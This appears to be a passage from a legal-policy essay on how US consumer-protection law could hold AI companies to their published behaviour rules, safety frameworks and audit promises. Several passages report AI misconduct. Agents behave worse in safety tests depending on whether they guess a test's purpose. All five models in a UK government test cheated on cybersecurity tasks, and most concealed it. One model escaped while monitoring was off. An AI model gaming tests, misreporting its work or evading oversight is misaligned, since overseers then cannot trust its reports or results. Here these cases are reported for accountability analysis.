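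The FTC sued in 2016, alleging that Volkswagen had deceived buyers by advertising the cars as "clean diesel". Volkswagen settled, and buyers eventually received more than $9.5 billion. (After *AMG*, the FTC could not get such a sum the same way today.) No court had to rule on the deception claim, but the FTC's theory was that the advertisements described cars driven on roads, so a laboratory result could not make them true.

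An AI company could cheat much as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, by recognizing the accounts that outside testers use and sending their questions to a more careful version of the model. This would be a serious undisclosed exception, and the company could not excuse it with statistics about the tested version. Testers can guard against it by buying access anonymously and comparing the answers with those they get through their official accounts.

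A model might also learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this, so comparing a company in this position to Volkswagen is unfair. The company could still be liable under Section 5, which does not require intent, if it published a test result as a description of the model's everyday behavior and that behavior was very different. Once the company knew about the difference, it would have to disclose it or stop citing the result.

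The best recent evidence suggests that AI agents can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

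If this holds more widely, a laboratory test could make a company look guiltier than it is, and OpenAI would have a reasonable answer to a plaintiff who relied on one. But OpenAI ran the study on agent safety tasks, and a chatbot that recognizes a question about whether it is human has probably guessed the test's purpose correctly. Testers should therefore hide the purpose by placing the question deep inside an ordinary conversation about something else, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations wherever possible. If the two rates differ, verification should rely on the rate in real use.

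Investigators need the log of what an agent did, and they should give little weight to the agent's own account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not disclose it when asked.

### Why process promises need records

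No amount of questioning a model can reveal whether its maker tested it before release.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to check process promises from outside. It divides the eight 2023 White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. It scores all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, using only what the companies had published. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent.

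A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof, not that the company broke its pledge. The pledges mostly did not require companies to publish evidence, and some companies had good reasons to keep quiet. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a detailed public account of that security could help thieves. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this pledge as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent later on. Only the lower figure fits their other numbers, because five companies with at most two-thirds of the points each cannot bring the average above 21 percent.)

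High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks on the pledge to label AI-generated sound and images, several of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Vague promises are hard for both people and AI to score. The two people who independently scored each item agreed 75.6 percent of the time before discussing their differences, about as well as AI graders did on the Model Spec, and they blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording.

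The study is most useful to a regulator as a list of documents to request. The FTC could not prove deception from a company's silence, but it could ask each company that scored zero what it had done.

An auditor checking the promise "we test every model for this before release" would start with a list of releases from the system that deploys models, because the testing team's list would omit any model the team never saw. The auditor would match each release to a test record with an earlier date, then read the records to see whether the tests covered the stated risk and what happened after a failure. With a few dozen releases, the auditor can check them all. With many more, the auditor can check a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen releases all have proper records, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of releases lack one. But because the company promised to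 test every model, a single missing record would contradict the promise.

An auditor would need different records to verify other promises. The auditor would check a pledge of computing power against usage logs and budgets. To check a claim that staff never slant a chatbot's answers through system messages, the auditor would need every system message the company had used, including those used in tests or written for particular customers.

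### Who does the checking

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts with deep access to nonpublic information verify developers' claims about safety and security. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how thorough an audit is, from a time-limited audit of a particular system at the lowest level to continuous checking at the highest, meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

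A scale like this would be useful in court because the word "audited" alone is so vague. A time-limited audit could reasonably support an adherence rate for one model, but it would be poor evidence that a company has no secret exemptions, since an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to share would not find them.

OpenAI has begun an experiment in giving outsiders deeper access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on November 16, 2026, names four outside organizations that will work with its internal systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see training data, source code, monitoring systems and unreleased model versions, and they can talk to staff. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes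 a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, which is close to the evidence a substantiation case would need.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

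These terms have some value. They at least let a reader learn that something is missing. A formal confirmation from OpenAI would also be a factual statement about its own conduct, without caveats about what models do, so a false one would be risky for the company. The most serious weakness is the restriction on employees' accounts, because some of the most damaging evidence in the complaints about rushed testing came from staff.

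In September, Sam Altman pledged that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, which is more than OpenAI's new safety program gives them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the program falls far short, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors. Altman's pledge is a process promise that is unusually easy to check, because assessors know what they were allowed to see. OpenAI can answer that it has called this a first phase, but that answer will get weaker if later phases bring no wider access.

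OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a false statement on a website, which the company can correct in an afternoon. If an assessor tells the company in March that a published claim is untrue and the report comes out in June, the company has knowingly left customers with a false claim for three months.

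Independence is harder to secure than access. The company being checked usually chooses the auditor, pays for the work and decides whether to hire it again. US law addresses the same problem in financial auditing by barring public companies' auditors from selling them many other services and by making the lead partner step down after five years. Nothing comparable applies to AI. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote them. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which gives it expertise but also a relationship to protect. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. A court could still use Goodfire's findings, but it should not treat them as an independent audit. Outside firms can also misrepresent their own checks, as TRUSTe's case shows.

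Outside auditing is about to become more common, at least in name. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

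The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House announced some in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by that date, which makes this commitment much harder to break than the others. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the meeting that produced the dates, so the agency can hardly say it was unaware of them.

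Hiring an auditor by a fixed date is a clear process promise that anyone with the signed contract can check, but it is a very small one. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since the minimum standards come a month after the hiring deadline, an auditor who starts on time may at first have little to audit against. The EU's rule on environmental goals, which requires regular expert checks, is stricter.

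The accord may therefore lead companies to make new claims before they have evidence for them. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 and describes its models as "independently audited" on January 2 would be telling customers that an audit was finished when it had barely begun. It could truthfully say that it had hired an auditor. To claim more, it should name the auditor and the model, quote the rule the auditor tested, and publish the adherence rate with its margin of error.

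## Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

A deception claim usually starts from something a company has published, so a company can lower its risk by publishing less. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that claim to be human equally often, and only one of them has a published rule against it. The FTC could bring a strong deception case against the company with the rule, but would need an omission or unfairness theory against the company without one. Lawyers for the company with the rule might soften it or take the page down, and customers would then know less. ICLE warned the FTC that an overbroad approach to deception could encourage AI providers to give consumers less information.

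If enforcement leads companies to promise less, the harm depends on which promises they withdraw. If a company withdraws a rule that its model breaks 8 percent of the time, customers mostly lose a false statement. The objection to enforcement is much stronger for promises that are true or nearly true, which a cautious lawyer might delete because nobody can guarantee them. Enforcement also gives a company a reason to stop checking whether its model follows a rule it has withdrawn, because a company that knows about a failure and stays silent is easier to sue than one that never looked.

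### Privacy policies and environmental claims

Companies' privacy policies grew longer after the FTC began enforcing them. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) analyzed more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites and found that they had more than doubled in length over two decades. The FTC brought most of its best-known privacy cases in those years, but websites also began collecting far more data, so enforcement may not be why the policies grew.

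The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a closer comparison because it took effect on a known date, in May 2018. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal, Harkous and Fawaz, 2020) compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 privacy policies. The later versions were considerably longer, covered more of what companies did with data, and were more specific on average, though many became less specific as they covered more. *Privacy Policies across the Ages* (Wagner, 2023) found that policies became longer and harder to read between 1996 and 2021, especially after new regulations took effect.

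These studies are weak evidence against the objection, because most of the companies had to publish a privacy policy. The GDPR requires a privacy notice, and since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post a policy.

Environmental goals are a better test, since companies have mostly been free to keep quiet about them. In 2022, the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies with climate targets and reported that about a quarter did not plan to publicize them, a practice known as greenhushing. The figure doesn't show that the companies feared lawsuits, and businesses have other reasons to keep quiet. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) compared audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with their websites. The businesses publicized only 30 percent of their sustainability practices,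 partly to avoid making customers feel guilty on holiday.

The clearest case of a law leading companies to say less comes from Canada. In June 2024, Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies to support environmental claims about their business using an "internationally recognized methodology", a term the amendment did not define. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website and said the new law was the reason. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed repealing parts of the amendment because the amendment was having the opposite of the desired effect.

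Some of what Pathways deleted may have been misleading, and the Competition Bureau was already investigating its advertising. But the episode suggests that liability is most likely to silence a company when the company must prove a claim by an accepted method and nobody knows which methods count. It is similarly unclear which method would prove that a model follows published rules about honesty, whereas a company can use its own records to prove that it kept a promise to test every release.

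### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known withdrawal of an AI commitment came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes an earlier description of the policy in which the company publicly promised not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic had also committed to meeting a demanding security standard in the future, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead. The company kept the safeguards it already had.

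Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

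Since the policy's second version, a footnote had weakened the old pledge by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund report that many people nonetheless took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. That is close to a deception problem in its own right, since the prominent statement was firmer than the footnote. Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version but concluded that admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That seems right for consumer law, because a pledge the company expects to abandon falsely reassures customers.

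Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and with Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The roadmap is a poor basis for a lawsuit over a missed goal, but a claim to have met a goal can be checked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic says it compared the system with outside researchers' results from April to September, so an investigator could ask for the comparison. The Risk Reports also describe safeguards already in place, and a false description of a present fact is easier to challenge than a conditional promise to pause.

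Earlier revisions also loosened particular terms. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it widened an exception to its security standard. The old text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders as well as those working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It began applying the standard the same month, so a reader could reasonably suspect that it had adjusted the requirement to fit what it could deliver.

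At least one change, however, has added oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

On November 30, while the FTC was already demanding documents and testimony, Anthropic announced new restraints. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company postponed a model's release by six weeks, limited employees' use of it, and said the delay could grow if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, but a complaint would have to rely on the company's own words, and the passages Johnson quotes concern release and internal use.

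In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Anthropic's chief executive also wrote that building AI safely was possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). This statement resembles the abandoned pledge but depends entirely on what the company believes. A plaintiff would need internal evidence that Anthropic had concluded AI could not be built safely and kept building it.

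### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it, and OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. A critic cited by Fortune (2025) objected that this made a mandatory test voluntary. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on risks that met five criteria, including being severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

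The same update let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception, which critics quoted widely, has conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The duty to announce the change is the most useful condition in a deception case. If OpenAI quietly lowered a safeguard because a rival had done so, the exception would not protect it.

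In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes: the attack and evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, applied the existing threshold and concluded that Astra met it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

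OpenAI's interim statements were more specific than the framework. OpenAI described monitoring that samples every token (the small unit of text a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. Constantin also reports that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, this was because OpenAI had underestimated the model. That admission badly weakens any defense in California's lawsuit that the monitoring worked but missed the attack.

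### Whether legal risk explains the revisions

Neither Anthropic's explanation of its February rewrite nor OpenAI's announcement of its April 2025 update mentions liability for deception. Both companies refer to competitors and say their methods for judging risk needed to change. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because a company that weakened a promise on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to say so.

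The timing offers a little more evidence. Both companies loosened their frameworks before the FTC and the states began their 2026 investigations and lawsuits, and both announced more detailed safeguards afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain much of that, and a few months is too short to judge the effect of lawsuits that no court has decided. Still, the record so far fits competition and technical difficulty better than fear of consumer law.

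Commitments could weaken even if nobody enforced them. Williams and Freund write that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks broadly like Anthropic's may treat its retreat as permission to lower their own promises without adding anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

### Requiring companies to publish

Legislators can stop companies from staying silent by requiring disclosure, as California and New York have done for large developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic says it has long advocated for transparency laws. Amodei now wants federal legislation to go further, with mandatory risk assessments, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies.

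A duty to publish doesn't guarantee useful promises. Anthropic meets its legal obligations partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Other companies could put the legal minimum in one document and their ambitions in another labeled nonbinding. Consumer law would still apply to false statements in the voluntary document, but a company could cut that document whenever it liked. The main harm to consumers would probably be longer texts that few can read, as happened with privacy policies.

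Extending the duty to model specifications would also raise constitutional problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law requiring AI companies to explain how their models treat political questions would face the same challenge. A requirement to publish test dates or failure rates would be easier to defend.

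### Demand from customers and insurers

Amodei argues that the market rewards responsible practices. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and it is mostly about recruits. Investors did not punish the November delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, although many things can move a share price in a day.

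Business customers have more power to insist on firm terms. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service can demand a maximum error rate in its contract and a refund if the model exceeds it. Insurers may ask for similar terms before covering the bank's losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, promotes this approach and has a commercial interest in it, because it offers insurance tied to its own safety standard and audits.

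Ordinary consumers would benefit only indirectly. They don't see private contracts, and users of free chatbots have nothing to bargain with. Some consumers would also pay higher prices to cover the cost of audits and premiums. If companies moved their firm promises into contracts with large customers and left only aspirations on their websites, everyone else would be worse off than they are now.

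### Limiting what regulators enforce

Regulators could reduce companies' incentive to withdraw documents by suing only over broken process promises and over failures that a company knew about and concealed. ICLE supports a similar limit, asking the FTC to pursue only concrete, material misrepresentations. Bilal Sayyed's proposal that the agency review only what it can verify would have similar results. Neither ICLE nor Sayyed proposes exactly this rule, and both would allow a case over a specific outcome promise that the company could not support.

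That exception is worth keeping. Without it, a company could publish "our model will not deny being an AI", run no tests, and escape liability because it knew of no failures. A competitor that tested its model and found problems would face more legal risk. Requiring evidence for firm promises about outcomes removes the advantage of not testing, and companies without that evidence can still write "we aim to".

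Consumers would lose some protection even then. If a company tested its chatbot sensibly, missed a serious failure, and left its promise on its website in good faith, customers who relied on the promise would have no deception claim. Under current law, the FTC could make the company correct the statement. A better compromise would restrict penalties and refunds in such cases but still allow orders to correct the text, since a correction is a small burden for an honest company.

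### A safe harbor for disclosed failures

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Congress created one in 1995 that limits private securities suits over forward-looking statements, such as company forecasts, if they carry meaningful warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for AI in the RISE Act of 2025. Her bill would shield developers from some suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developer publishes its model specification and a description of the model's known limitations. It would not protect knowing misrepresentation. SB 53's good-faith exemption already offers similar protection for false statements about catastrophic risk.

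A version for behavior commitments could require a company to publish its test method and measured failure rate beside each rule, and to update them promptly when it learns of a new problem. It should exclude secret exemptions and tests the company never ran. It would encourage disclosures like Anthropic's in October 2024, which included an evaluation that finished three days late. Outsiders were unlikely to discover the delay, and punishing the company for admitting it would discourage other companies from making similar disclosures.

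A safe harbor would add little for failures a company has fully disclosed, since a specific caveat beside the rule already protects it. It would mainly help a company whose honest measurement turned out to be wrong. For example, a company might report a failure rate of 0.5 percent from good general tests, while the true rate among teenagers using companion characters was 5 percent. Those teenagers and their parents would have relied on the published figure, but the safe harbor would bar their claim. Lawmakers could limit this harm by requiring separate tests for groups the company knows are at risk, and by ending the protection once the company receives credible evidence that its figure is wrong.
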